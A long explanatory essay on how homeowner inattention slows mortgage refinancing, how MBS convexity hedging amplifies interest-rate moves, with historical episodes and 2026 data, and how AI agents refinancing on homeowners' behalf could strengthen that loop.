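Denmark offers a cleaner test. Danish homeowners also have long-term fixed-rate mortgages that they can repay early without penalty. As long as they don't take out extra cash, they can refinance without a credit check, even if they owe more than the house is worth, and they can add the fees to the loan. In *Sources of Inaction in Household Finance*, Andersen, Campbell and colleagues (2020) followed about 615,000 Danish households from 2009 to 2017, using government records of their mortgages, income, wealth and education.

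Households whose rate gap was above Agarwal and colleagues' threshold refinanced at a rate of 7.6 percent a quarter. Four years after a mortgage first crossed the threshold, there was still about a 50 percent chance that the household had not refinanced. On average, households missed savings of 0.43 percent of their mortgage balance a year, or about 2,700 kroner ($400), out of a possible 0.98 percent.

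Andersen and colleagues separate two reasons for the delay. Some households hold out for larger savings, as if refinancing carried an extra charge for things like the time and bother involved. This charge averaged about 10,400 kroner and was highest for middle-aged and wealthy people, whose time is probably worth more. Other households, which the researchers call "asleep", don't look at their mortgage at all in a given quarter, whatever they could save. In an average quarter 87 percent of households were asleep, and the share was higher among older, poorer and less educated people.

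### How inaction spreads out a wave

Inertia costs households money, but it also spreads their refinancing over time. Andersen and colleagues simulated a sudden drop in mortgage rates of 1.72 points, enough to make refinancing worthwhile for 90 percent of a sample of Danish borrowers, and held rates there for three years. When all the households were perfectly rational, 90 percent refinanced in the first quarter and none did later. When they were attentive but faced the hidden cost, a little over 60 percent refinanced, again all in the first quarter. Refinancing built up gradually only when some households were not paying attention.

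So reluctance makes a wave smaller, and inattention spreads it over a longer period. As a rough illustration, suppose a random 13 percent of households look at their mortgages each quarter and refinance if it would save them money. Of those who could gain, 13 percent refinance in the first quarter, 43 percent within a year and 81 percent within three years. This slower pace gives lenders time to process the applications and gives investors who hedge their mortgages time to adjust.

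Measures that help households can remove this delay. Andersen and colleagues also simulated an advertising campaign that wakes half of the sleeping households, and found that it raised refinancing far more than making fees proportional to loan size. In the rough illustration, the same campaign would raise the share who refinance in the first quarter from 13 percent to about 57 percent. Prompter refinancing would also affect the price of new loans, because slow borrowers currently help pay for the low rates that fast borrowers get, according to *Refinancing Frictions, Mortgage Pricing and Redistribution* (Berger, Milbradt and colleagues, 2024).

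The illustration assumes that households start paying attention independently of one another, but in Denmark they did not. Denmark had large refinancing waves in 2010, 2012 and 2014–15. In the model of Andersen and colleagues, the busy quarters were mainly those when more households than usual were paying attention, not those when falling rates had pushed many past their thresholds. Danish internet searches about refinancing rose and fell with the waves.

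## How hedging amplifies a move in interest rates

Most homeowners take months or years to act on a fall in mortgage rates. Investors who hedge their mortgage holdings act much sooner, because they trade on expected refinancing without waiting for borrowers to repay.

Suppose borrowers repay 1 percent of the loans in a pool each month, so the average loan lasts about 100 months. Mortgage rates then fall, and investors expect borrowers to repay 2 percent a month from then on, the plateau that Berger and colleagues measured. The expected life of the average loan drops to about 50 months on the day rates fall, so the refinancing affects the bond market almost at once, even though it may take years.

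### The loop, step by step

1. Interest rates fall, perhaps because of weak economic news.
2. Investors expect more homeowners to refinance.
3. The expected life of existing mortgages gets shorter, and the duration of MBS shrinks with it.
4. Hedgers buy Treasuries or receive fixed in swaps to restore their duration.
5. Their buying raises bond prices, which lowers interest rates further. Investors then expect still more refinancing, and the loop continues from step 2.

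When rates rise instead, hedgers sell bonds, which pushes rates up further. A convexity event is a self-reinforcing move in rates, up or down, caused by this hedging.

Perli and Sack (2003), in *Does Mortgage Hedging Amplify Movements in Long-term Interest Rates?*, calculated that a half-point fall in rates in the spring of 2003 would have required MBS investors as a group to receive fixed payments on $289 billion of new ten-year swaps to keep their duration unchanged. The actual figure would have been smaller because many of these investors did not hedge.

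Some hedgers buy options, commonly swaptions, so that they don't have to trade every time rates move. A swaption gives its owner the right to enter a swap later at a rate agreed today. It protects the owner but doesn't remove the loop because, as Perli and Sack point out, the seller takes on the negative convexity and may well hedge by buying bonds as rates fall and selling them as rates rise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also borrow with callable debt, which they can repay early if rates fall. This passes the exposure to their lenders.

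The loop eventually weakens. Negative convexity fades once market rates are far from the rates in the pools, so each further move calls for less hedging. Refinancing also weakens the loop, because the new loans go into new pools with a longer duration, which investors can buy instead of Treasuries. In the model in *Mortgage Risk and the Yield Curve* (Malkhozov, Mueller and colleagues, 2016), investors run short of duration only because borrowers refinance gradually. Investors know that many of the old loans will soon be gone, but they can't yet buy the replacements.

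### The loop gain

The total move in rates depends on the loop gain, κ, which is the further move caused by reactions to an initial move, divided by that initial move.

Call the first move m. Hedgers react to it and move rates by another κm. They react to that as well, which adds κ × κm, or κ²m, and so on:

Total move = m + κm + κ²m + κ³m + …

Multiplying the total by κ gives the same series without its first term, so the total minus κ times the total equals m. As long as κ is less than 1, this means:

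Total move = m / (1 − κ)

If κ is 0.2, a first fall of 50 basis points leads to further falls of 10, 2, 0.4 and so on, which bring the total to 62.5. The total grows faster and faster as κ approaches 1. A rise in κ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total move by about an eighth, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it. If κ were 1 or more, the total would have no limit, and rates would keep moving until something reduced κ.

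The loop gain is the product of three quantities:

κ = (change in MBS duration per basis point) × (share of that change that hedgers offset) × (change in rates per dollar of bonds traded)

The change in duration, expressed here in dollars of ten-year bonds, depends on how strongly homeowners respond to interest rates. The share of this change that hedgers offset depends on who owns the mortgages. The effect of each trade on rates depends on how willing other investors are to take the opposite side.

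If those other investors had unlimited money and no fear of losses, they would sell to the hedgers at almost the same price as before, and κ would be close to zero. Malkhozov and colleagues assume that the banks, hedge funds and fund managers selling to the hedgers dislike risk and want a better price for taking on more. Their model produces the same series as above, and κ rises with both negative convexity and investors' dislike of risk.

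### Estimates from option prices

Hedgers don't usually announce their trades, so Perli and Sack looked for the effect of hedging on volatility. If hedging amplifies every move in rates, rates should be more volatile when hedgers need to trade more. Swaption prices measure expected volatility, since an option is worth more when rates are likely to move a long way.

Perli and Sack measured expected volatility using weekly data from January 1997 to May 2003 on three-month options to enter a ten-year swap. They removed the part that moved with the volatility in two-year options, because they thought hedging would have only short-lived effects. The remainder rose with all three signs of hedging they tested: the convexity of outstanding MBS, the duration that MBS had lost to expected prepayment, and the dollar volume of refinancing.

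The table shows the average estimates for the first five months of 2003, when hedging was unusually heavy, and the loop gain, κ, that each implies. If hedging makes a move 16 percent larger, then 1/(1 − κ) is 1.16 and κ is 0.14.

| Sign of hedging | Amplification | Total after a first move of 50 basis points | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity of MBS | 16% | 58 | 0.14 |
| Duration lost to prepayment | 22% | 61 | 0.18 |
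| Volume of refinancing | 28% | 64 | 0.22 |

In their conclusion, Perli and Sack give the range as 16 to 30 percent, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.14 to 0.23. The lower end has better support because convexity measures how much hedgers will have to trade if rates move, while refinancing volume measures what borrowers have already done. The loop gain was probably lower in most other years. In 1997, the market's average convexity in dollars was about a third of its 2003 level.

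Swaption prices might also rise because homeowners who refinance get new loans with new prepayment options, and MBS investors may buy swaptions to protect themselves. This demand could raise prices even if interest rates were no more volatile than before.

Duarte (2006), in *The Causal Effect of Mortgage Refinancing on Interest-Rate Volatility*, tried to separate the two effects. More refinancing was followed by higher volatility in swaption prices, even after allowing for the level and slope of interest rates across maturities, which is evidence against the traditional theory that hedging has no effect. Duarte then built a model for pricing swaptions that included refinancing. It predicted the later volatility of actual interest rates better than a model without refinancing, which suggests that hedging moves rates as well as option prices. But its predictions were biased, which should not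 have happened if refinancing affected both kinds of volatility equally. Duarte therefore could not rule out that demand for options explains part of the result.

Perli and Sack argue that the two explanations are linked. A dealer who sells a swaption can cover the risk by trading bonds or swaps as rates move, and the more volatile the dealer expects rates to be, the more it expects this trading to cost. If hedging added nothing to volatility, dealers could meet the extra demand for swaptions without raising their prices. This seems right for a dealer with plenty of capital, but one who already had many swaptions outstanding might charge more anyway.

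### Estimates from bond returns

The loop should also affect bond returns. If hedgers push rates too high during a sell-off, rates should later fall back, and investors who bought bonds when rates were near their peak should earn unusually high returns.

Malkhozov and colleagues looked for this pattern in US data from December 1989 to December 2012 by comparing the duration of outstanding MBS with the return on Treasuries over the following year. A one-standard-deviation increase in MBS duration added as much interest-rate risk to the market as $368 billion of new ten-year Treasuries. In the year after such an increase, ten-year Treasuries earned 3.81 percentage points more than usual, relative to one-year bonds. A ten-year zero-coupon bond has a duration of about 10, so investors would earn this extra return if its yield started about 38 basis points too high and then fell back.

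Returns on inflation-protected Treasuries also rose, by 1.99 points. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from changing fears about inflation.

The effect did not last long. Shocks to MBS duration had a half-life of about four months, and Malkhozov and colleagues found little additional effect on returns after the first year. They note that Hanson (2014) reported similar results for Treasury returns. Perli and Sack only assumed that the effect was brief, so these findings are better evidence that it was.

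A rough calculation from the three parts of the loop gain suggests that these numbers are plausible. Malkhozov and colleagues cite an estimate that the Federal Reserve's first large bond-buying program lowered ten-year yields by 91 basis points. The program removed about twice as much duration as the $368 billion shock would add, so it lowered yields by about 12 basis points for every $100 billion of ten-year bonds. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac held $1.38 trillion of mortgages and MBS at the end of 2002, when more than $4 trillion of MBS was outstanding. Suppose they accounted for a third of the market's convexity and were the only investors who hedged. A half-point move would have led them to trade about $96 billion, a third of Perli and Sack's $289 billion, moving rates by another 12 basis points. The loop gain would then be about 0.24, close to the top of Perli and Sack's range.

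The 38 basis points imply a much stronger loop. They come from the duration of all MBS, whether or not the owners hedged, so they should be compared with the full $289 billion. At that ratio, a first move of 50 basis points would have caused a further move of 30, which is a loop gain of 0.6. Hedging would then have more than doubled every move in rates in 2003, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence from options. A likely reason for the mismatch is that MBS duration is high after rates have risen, so if rates tend to overshoot and fall back for any other reason, some of that pattern will look like an effect of mortgages.

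### Other reasons for rates to overshoot

Hanson, Lucca and Wright found this sort of overshooting in US data from 2000 to 2019 (*Rate-Amplifying Investor Demand and the Excess Sensitivity of Long-Term Interest Rates*, 2020). When the one-year Treasury yield rose by 100 basis points in a month, the ten-year yield rose by 66. Over the next six months, the ten-year yield was expected to fall by 36, more than half of its initial rise. They found no such reversal in data from 1971 to 1999.

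Mortgage refinancing is one of three explanations that Hanson and colleagues tested. Another is that some investors expect recent changes in rates to continue, so they sell long-term bonds after rates rise. The third is that some investors "reach for yield" by buying long-term bonds when short-term rates are too low to give them the income they want. The researchers found evidence for the first two explanations, but less for reaching for yield.

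Hanson and colleagues' results do not cleanly separate these causes. After 2000, both recent changes in interest rates and the gap between market rates and borrowers' rates helped predict bond returns. When the researchers used both predictors together, each had a noticeably smaller effect than it did alone. We would expect this if refinancing caused part of the overshooting and something else caused the rest.

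They found similar changes over time in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, where thirty-year mortgages with the right to repay early without a penalty are rare. This suggests that other investors can produce the same pattern, though it does not show that refinancing is unimportant, because American rates affect bond markets abroad. Hanson and colleagues mention European insurers and pension funds, which owe payments far into the future. When rates fall, the duration of those debts grows by more than the duration of the bonds these institutions own, so they have to buy long-term bonds, much as an American mortgage hedger does.

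The refinancing loop might also have become stronger after 2000, because MBS grew from an average of 21 percent of the broad US bond index in 1976–99 to 33 percent in 2000–19, and refinancing became cheaper and easier. When borrowers respond more readily to a good offer, hedgers have to trade more. Before 2000, a one-point change in the gap between market rates and borrowers' rates changed the duration of the MBS index by 0.19. Afterward, the same change moved it by 0.91, almost five times as much.

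Convexity and volatility can also affect each other. Malkhozov and colleagues found that more negative convexity was followed by more volatile rates, especially for bonds with maturities of two to three years. But the volatility of longer-term yields also helped to predict later convexity, as we would expect if volatility changes the value of borrowers' option to refinance.

### The sell-offs of 1994 and 2003

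Between February and May 1994, the Federal Reserve raised its target for short-term rates by 1.25 percentage points. Long-term rates normally rise by less than short-term rates when the Fed does this, but this time they had started to climb in October 1993 and were 1.33 points higher by May.

Fernald, Keane and Mosser (1994), in *Mortgage Security Hedging and the Yield Curve*, concluded that mortgage hedging may have magnified the rise in rates. Homeowners had just refinanced during the 1992–93 wave, so many loans had rates close to the market rate, where negative convexity is greatest. As rates rose, the duration of MBS increased more than their holders expected, and those who hedged sold Treasuries.

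The main hedgers were probably securities dealers, since the portfolios of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still fairly small. Duarte cites estimates from Fernald and colleagues that dealers held more than $50 billion of MBS in 1993–94, while the Treasury issued about $45 billion of new five- to ten-year debt per quarter in 1993. Hedge funds were active too. One, Long-Term Capital Management, held up to $20 billion of MBS at times between 1994 and 1997.

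The case that hedging amplified the 1994 rise in interest rates rests mainly on timing and on the size of these holdings, and there are other explanations. *The Anatomy of the Bond Market Turbulence of 1994* (1996) examines selling by foreign investors, spillovers from other markets and the tendency of volatile markets to stay volatile, and finds that the last has strong explanatory power. This finding doesn't rule out hedging, because a hedging loop could be one reason volatility persists.

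By 2003, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the most important hedgers. Malkhozov and colleagues report that the two companies' mortgage portfolios had grown from about $200 billion in the 1990s to almost $1.6 trillion. Both companies tried to keep their duration gap, the difference in duration between their assets and their debts, within a range around zero. According to Duarte, seven leading dealers interviewed by Federal Reserve staff in the summer of 2004 said that the two companies made up more than half of the demand for interest-rate options.

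Other traders closely watched Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs). Harley Bassman of Simplify Asset Management recalls that "the biggest number was the monthly GSE duration gap", more important to the market than inflation or employment data. Hedge funds and dealers tried to trade before the two companies did, according to *Fannie, Freddie mortgage buying unlikely to drive rates*, an early 2026 article on Risk.net. These early trades pushed rates in the same direction as the companies' own trades, which made the loop faster and larger.

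Perli and Sack's data end on May 23, 2003, a few weeks before the sell-off began, so they describe the conditions that led up to it. Expected prepayment had already taken an unusual amount of duration out of MBS, and a rise in rates would bring it back. Rates rose sharply in June. Malz and colleagues treat both 1994 and 2003 as convexity events, and say rates rose about as much in 2003 as in 2013, when they rose 1.2 percentage points.

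If Perli and Sack's range also held during the sell-off, hedging contributed about 0.17 to 0.28 percentage points of a 1.2-point rise. Most of the rise probably had other causes, even in this best-known convexity event. Hedging may have affected the speed of the rise more than its final size.

### Why 2013 was different

In early 2013, interest rates were near record lows and many mortgages had rates close to the market rate. The ten-year Treasury yield then rose from 1.70 percent in early May to 2.90 percent in August. The rise should have led hedgers to sell heavily, as they had ten years before, but according to Malz and colleagues, hedging was more muted than in 1994 or 2003 and probably added only modestly to the rise.

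They attribute this to a change in who owned the mortgages. After the 2008 crisis, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and required them to shrink their portfolios, while the Federal Reserve bought MBS to support the economy. The Federal Reserve doesn't hedge, so it had no reason to sell when duration grew.

By early summer 2013, the Federal Reserve owned slightly more than 20 percent of outstanding MBS but a much larger share of their negative convexity, because it had bought mostly new securities, and in May 2013 the mortgages made since 2010 had the greatest negative convexity. Private investors had borne all of this risk before the crisis.

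The comparison between 2003 and 2013 is useful because homeowners had the same right to refinance in both years and rates rose by a similar amount. It is imperfect because rates rose more gradually in 2013, which Malz and colleagues take as a sign that hedging was not driving the market. A slower rise also gives hedgers more time to trade and other investors more time to buy from them, so it may have been both a cause and a result of the calm.

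Malkhozov and colleagues provide some separate support. In their data, MBS duration had less effect on later bond returns when the Federal Reserve held a larger share of MBS. But the data end in 2012, about four years after the Fed began buying MBS, so the result could partly reflect the many other effects of the financial crisis.

### Who holds and hedges mortgages in 2026

The Federal Reserve and commercial banks, which do little hedging, together owned about half of the MBS market at the end of 2025, according to *Fannie, Freddie mortgage buying unlikely to drive rates*. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had $272 billion in their portfolios, equal to about 3 percent of outstanding MBS. At the end of 2008, they had $1.6 trillion and owned about 20 percent of all agency MBS, according to the New York Fed.

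Their holdings of agency MBS rose by $57.6 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to the housing economist Tom Lawler (McBride, 2026, *Lawler*). That is less than President Trump's order for $200 billion of purchases suggested.

The two companies also seem to be hedging less tightly than they once did. National Mortgage News' *Fannie, Freddie boost risk to levels that once shook Wall Street* (2026) reported in June that their duration gaps had widened sharply. Lawler found that their potential losses from a rise in rates were very high by July and still high in October, despite a small decline. A company that lets its duration grow as rates rise is not selling bonds to offset the increase, which weakens the loop for now. If the companies later closed the gap after another rise in rates, they would have to sell when others might be selling too.

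Other changes have strengthened the loop. The Federal Reserve stopped buying MBS after inflation rose, and hedge funds and other private investors, who usually hedge, have taken its place. 华尔街见闻's *美债市场“怪兽”回归？* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, cites a Barclays estimate that MBS with coupons of 5 percent or more were worth over $2 trillion, about four times as much as three years earlier. It also cites Bassman's estimate that about a third of outstanding MBS were trading close to face value, where duration is most sensitive to interest rates.

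The Federal Reserve bought most of its holdings when mortgage rates were much lower, so it probably owns little of this newer debt. Its share of the market's convexity was much larger than its share of the securities in 2013, but in 2026 it is probably the smaller of the two, so private investors bear more of the risk than their share of the securities would indicate.

Goldman Sachs estimated that the sell-off of May 2026 increased active hedgers' exposure by the equivalent of $40 billion of ten-year Treasuries, according to the same report. At 12 basis points per $100 billion, offsetting that whole increase would have raised ten-year yields by about 5 basis points. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the Treasury market is much larger than it was when the Federal Reserve made its first purchases.

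Rates kept rising. By October, the ten-year yield was about 130 basis points higher than in late February and the thirty-year mortgage rate had reached 7.4 percent, according to *Analysis-US yield surge triggers mortgage hedging, adds to bond market pressure* (Matthews and Chavez-Dreyfuss, 2026). The article describes several signs of hedging. In September, MBS returned 0.96 percentage points less than Treasuries of similar duration, their worst month since March 2023. The number of outstanding contracts in one type of swap future more than doubled in a year. By early October, investors had made nine very large trades in these futures, each with at least as much interest-rate exposure as about $250 million of ten-year bonds.

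This evidence is indirect. Investors use swap futures for many purposes, and MBS can do badly simply because people are selling them. If each of the nine trades was the minimum size, they total a little over $2 billion of bonds, which is small for the Treasury market.

Most of the analysts Matthews and Chavez-Dreyfuss quote think hedging has mattered less than in past sell-offs. Some point out that the effect weakens as rates rise and more borrowers have no reason to refinance. Amrut Nashikkar of Barclays warned in June that investors were underestimating the mortgage market's power to disrupt interest rates. By October, Nashikkar said so many mortgages had rates far below the market's that further sell-offs would be "less destabilizing". The two statements are consistent, since rates had risen in the meantime.

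James Wang of US Bank attributed the sell-off mainly to expectations about monetary policy. A war had pushed up oil prices, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates several times. The loop gain therefore seems to be well below its 2003 level, although mortgages made in the past three years could still cause trouble because many have rates close to the market rate.

### Homeowners and hedgers

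Homeowners trigger a convexity event. Because so many of them respond to the same signal, investors can predict a large change in prepayment from a small change in interest rates. If homeowners refinanced at random times, regardless of rates, a fall in rates would not shorten the expected life of their loans, and hedgers would have nothing to offset.

The feedback comes from a much smaller group of traders, not from homeowners. In 2003, the destabilizing trades came mostly from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the traders who tried to get ahead of them. Homeowners had the same right to repay in 2003 and 2013, and the main difference between those years was who owned their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both aimed for a duration gap near zero, so they had to trade in the same direction whenever rates moved. By the measure of effective independence, they counted as little more than one decision-maker,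 with more than a trillion dollars of mortgages to hedge.

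## What changes when AI agents refinance for millions of homeowners

AI agents would not change a homeowner's right to refinance or an investor's reasons to hedge. They would change how promptly homeowners use that right. The argument that this could destabilize interest rates has five steps:

1. Agents remove the inertia, and some of the cost, that now keep homeowners from refinancing.
2. They act on the same mortgage rate at nearly the same time.
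3. Investors have to hedge the result.
4. The hedging is large relative to what the bond market can absorb.
5. Mortgage prices and contracts do not adjust first.

If any one of these is false, the danger to the bond market is small, although agents could still change who pays what for a mortgage.

### Agents remove inertia and cost

Over the past 25 years, only about 29 percent of American homeowners who had an opportunity to refinance did so in a given year, according to Morgan Stanley's *The Overlooked AI Disruption in Home Financing* (2026). In the bank's base case, AI raises that share to 60 percent. In Morgan Stanley's *How AI Could Simplify the Mortgage Market* (2026), Jay Bacow of the bank's research department calls this a scenario and says most of it is three to five years away. He also notes that fewer than half of borrowers who got a quote asked more than one lender. An agent could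 request quotes from thirty lenders and upload the documents, so the homeowner would only have to press a button.

Half of the eligible borrowers refinance in about two years at an annual rate of 29 percent, and in nine months at 60 percent. The faster rate would be a big change from recent habits, but human borrowers came close to it in the 2003 wave, when prepayment reached an annual rate of about 55 percent.

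For investors, borrowers' inattention matters much more than the upfront costs of refinancing. In a 2024 study of mortgage pricing, Berger and colleagues calculated how changes in each would affect the average mortgage rate if all borrowers were alike. Raising attention from half its estimated average to one and a half times that average pushed mortgage rates up by 50 basis points, while the same proportional change in upfront costs moved them by only 6 basis points. Upfront costs mostly prevent refinancings that would save borrowers little and so cost investors little, whereas inattention also prevents those that would save borrowers a great deal.

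Agents may not reach the people who are slowest to refinance. In Berger and colleagues' data, 45 percent of borrowers, weighted by loan size, almost never paid attention to their mortgage, while 6 percent did so more than twice a year. If the attentive 6 percent get agents first, very little changes. The slow borrowers tend to be younger, which might make them quicker to try AI, but they also tend to have lower incomes and credit scores, so banks may still reject them even if they use an agent.

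Homeowners will also still have to pay closing costs. These generally don't vary with the size of the loan, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Unlocking the Significant Potential of Mortgage Refinancing* (2026), so they burden people with small mortgages most. A $5,000 bill is 5 percent of a $100,000 loan but 1.25 percent of a $400,000 loan. Some banks are also keeping agents out of their customers' accounts altogether.

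A good agent would also turn down some offers that people now accept. *Optimal Mortgage Refinancing with Inattention* (Berger, Milbradt and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who rarely looks at mortgage rates should settle for a smaller saving, because they may not look again for years. An agent that checks every day can wait for a bigger one.

But inertia could fall even if few homeowners use agents, because lenders are automating too. Large lenders and servicers are introducing AI tools that spot customers who could refinance and that cut weeks from the process, according to Mortgage Professional's *Refinance-ready borrowers are piling up* (2026). T.J. Connelly, chief investment officer of the mortgage REIT Dynex Capital, told analysts in July that the limit on speed is now how soon the borrower will "answer the text message or phone call", according to Webull's *Dynex Cap Reports Q2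 2026 Results* (2026). Lenders using these tools earn money on every new loan, so they have less reason than homeowners using their own agents to wait for the best moment.

Some evidence suggests that prompting and technology already speed up refinancing. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment in Ireland in which letters and reminders raised the share of borrowers who refinanced within six months by 5.4 percentage points. In their American data, customers of nonbank lenders refinanced faster than customers of banks by about one percentage point a month, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Inertia seems likely to fall a good deal, but it is less clear how far costs will fall.

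### They act on the same rate at nearly the same time

In the earlier example, a million households with identical loans all refinanced when the market rate reached 6.5 percent. Real loans have very different rates, so identical agents would refinance them at different market rates. The shares in the table below are for the third quarter of 2025 and come from Barchart's *As Buyers Adjust to 6%-Plus Rates, the Share of Higher-Rate Mortgages*, which uses federal data. The other columns show the market rate at which an agent would refinance a $300,000 loan under the exact rule of Agarwal and colleagues.

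| Rate on the existing loan | Share of loans | Agent acts at (cost $6,000) | Agent acts at (cost $1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3% | 20.0% | under 1.7% | under 2.4% |
| 3% to 4% | 31.5% | 1.7% to 2.7% | 2.4% to 3.4% |
| 4% to 5% | 17.1% | 2.7% to 3.7% | 3.4% to 4.4% |
| 5% to 6% | 10.2% | 3.7% to 4.7% | 4.4% to 5.4% |
| 6% or more | 21.2% | 4.7% or more | 5.4% or more |

Half of these borrowers pay less than 4 percent. At the higher cost, their agents would do nothing unless mortgage rates fell below the record low of 2.7 percent. The average rate on a new thirty-year loan was 7.21 percent in early December 2026, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026). Almost nobody has a loan worth replacing at that rate, so even a perfect agent would refinance few loans today.

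The protection is slowly wearing off as people move and take out new loans. The share of loans with rates of 5 percent or more grew from 31 percent to 34 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to *FHFA's Q2 National Mortgage Database* (McBride, 2026). Newer loans are also larger. In dollars, loans at 5 percent or more made up over 40 percent of mortgage debt by September, up from about 10 percent at the end of 2022, according to Mortgage Professional.

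Morgan Stanley estimates that AI would add $2.1 trillion of refinancing if mortgage rates fell to 5.5 percent, about 1.7 points below their December level. At that rate, agents would replace loans with rates of 6.8 percent or more if refinancing cost $6,000, and 6.1 percent or more if it cost $1,500. The second group is nearly all of the loans in the table's bottom row, or about a fifth of all loans, so the wave of refinancing would be large but most homeowners would not take part.

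The $2.1 trillion looks too high for a single year. If the share of eligible borrowers who act rises from 29 to 60 percent, $6.8 trillion of loans would have to be eligible to produce that much extra refinancing. Loans at 5 percent or more make up only about $5.6 trillion of the $14 trillion market, and those below 5.5 percent would gain nothing. The bank also expects 1.2 million households to save an average of $3,583 a year, and $2.1 trillion divided among them would be $1.75 million each. The total may cover several years or include other kinds of borrowing. In the podcast, Bacow's colleague Jeff Adelson mentions $600 billion, apparently as the extra lending from agents. That would be $500,000 per household, much closer to the size of a real mortgage. Bacow says refinancing would be about 40 percent higher than the bank now expects if rates fell by one point.

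The spread of loan rates also protects the market less when rates fall suddenly. Suppose borrowers have loans at 6.8 to 7.8 percent, and each borrower's agent waits for a drop of 1.3 points. If the market rate slides gradually to 5.5 percent, borrowers with 7.8 percent loans refinance at 6.5 percent and those with 6.8 percent loans refinance at 5.5 percent, so the new rates are as far apart as the old ones. If the market rate drops to 5.5 percent in a week, all of them get 5.5 percent loans, and their agents will all act together the next time, at 4.2 percent. Today's slow borrowers prevent some of this bunching because they refinance months apart and at different rates.

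Lenders' backlogs, which now spread a wave of refinancing over time, may also shrink. Morgan Stanley puts the average time to close a loan at 40 to 45 days, while the largest lenders that have invested most in technology take 12 to 20 days. Adelson expects AI to let lenders handle more loans with the same staff, so they would not need to hire for every wave. Overall, agents would probably act in several large groups, each refinancing when the market rate falls to a different level, and a fast fall in rates could lead several groups to refinance within weeks.

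### Someone has to hedge the result

When borrowers respond more strongly to a fall in rates, the duration of their mortgages shrinks more. Bacow expects mortgages to become more negatively convex and the investors who hold them to buy more duration as rates fall. Bacow also expects more demand for swaptions that pay off only after a large fall in rates, since that is when agents would refinance the most.

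Dynex, for example, has borrowed about eight times its own capital to buy MBS. To limit its losses if rates rise, it pays fixed on interest rate swaps and has sold thirty-year Treasury futures. If rates fell and its mortgages shortened, it would have too much protection and would need to cancel some swaps or buy back some futures. Either trade would add to demand for long-term bonds.

Dynex is preparing for faster refinancing by buying specified pools, whose loans have known features that make refinancing less likely, such as small balances. Connelly expects these pools to become more valuable, and said in July that the market had not fully priced in the difference. Buying them protects Dynex but not the market as a whole, because other investors have to own the loans that are easy to refinance. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80 percent of the mortgages in Fannie Mae and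 Freddie Mac securities are sold forward, in a market where buyers know only a few general features of the pool they will get. If investors pick out the loans that are less likely to be refinanced, the loans left in that market will be refinanced faster on average. Pools of small loans might also protect investors less if AI cuts the fixed costs of refinancing.

Agents would not change who owns the mortgages. The Federal Reserve and commercial banks, which do little hedging, still own about half of the market. But agents would refinance recent loans first, and private investors who usually hedge have bought many of those.

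### The hedging is large relative to the market

Perli and Sack's estimates for 2003 imply a loop gain between 0.14 and 0.23. Loop gain is proportional to convexity, so if agents made mortgages 50% more convex and nothing else changed, it would rise to between 0.21 and 0.345. The table shows the effect on a first move of 50 basis points, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured how much convexity agents would add, and the first row assumes a loop much weaker than the one in 2003.

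| Loop gain before | Loop gain after | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Total move before | Total move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 53 | 54 |
| 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 58 | 63 |
| 0.23 | 0.345 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 65 | 76 |

Agents would do the most damage where the loop is already strong. They add 11 basis points to the total move in the bottom row, compared with about 1 in the top row. The loop gain now seems to be well below its 2003 level, so the top row may be closer to present conditions. The bottom row could become relevant again if active hedgers owned as large a share of the market's convexity as they did in 2003.

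Even in the bottom row, rates stop moving. The loop gain would reach 1 only if convexity were more than four times its 2003 level. That would be a large increase, but large changes are possible. In Hanson and colleagues' data, MBS duration became almost five times as sensitive to borrowers' incentives after 2000.

The agents' speed matters less than one might expect, because hedgers already act on expected refinancing. Agents would make hedgers trade more, but not sooner.

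Faster refinancing could calm the market in one respect. In the model of Malkhozov and colleagues, investors are short of duration only until new pools replace the refinanced loans. If agents and lenders completed refinancing in three weeks, the shortage would be larger but end much sooner. It would not disappear, because investors start hedging before rates fall to the level at which agents act. On the evidence so far, the net effect could be helpful or harmful when rates fall quickly, and would probably be harmful when rates hover just above that level for months.

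Investors now have to guess when homeowners will start paying attention, and a news story about record low rates can upset their forecasts. If every borrower had an agent with a known rule, investors could calculate prepayment almost exactly. That would make mortgages easier to price, and investors might accept a slightly lower return in exchange. But they would still need to hedge, and knowing exactly when borrowers will refinance would lead them all to make the same trade at the same moment. Hedge funds would also know when to trade ahead of them.

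### Prices and contracts do not adjust first

If investors expect faster refinancing, they can demand a higher mortgage rate to make up for it. Berger and colleagues built a model to estimate how much higher. In the model, borrowers check mortgage rates at random times and refinance if the market rate is lower than their own. Some borrowers check often and others almost never. Lenders can't charge the two types different rates, so they offer everyone one rate at which investors break even on average.

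The assumption of a single rate is close to how the American market works. Fair-lending law restricts pricing that disadvantages protected groups, and lenders who sell their loans forward have little reason to sort borrowers by how quickly they refinance. In the data, the month the loan was made, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 95 percent of the variation in mortgage rates.

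Berger and colleagues estimated borrowers' attention from the records of about 250,000 people between 2005 and 2017, and sorted them into five groups. The table shows, in basis points a year, how much more or less each group pays than the average borrower, and than it would if lenders could charge each group its own rate.

| How often the group looks | Compared with the average borrower | Compared with having its own rate |
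|---|---|---|
| Almost never | +38 | +60 |
| Every 9 years | −7 | +10 |
| Every 3.6 years | −28 | −22 |
| Every 18 months | −46 | −58 |
| Every 5 months | −62 | −121 |

The borrowers who refinance fastest pay 100 basis points less than the slowest. If lenders set a separate rate for them, they would pay about 125 basis points more (121 in the breakdown below), so slow borrowers are subsidizing them. Much of the subsidy comes from the cost of making loans. Lenders recover most of that cost through a higher interest rate over the life of the loan, and a borrower who refinances after a year has paid back very little of it. Without these costs, the subsidy to the fastest group would fall to 40 basis points.

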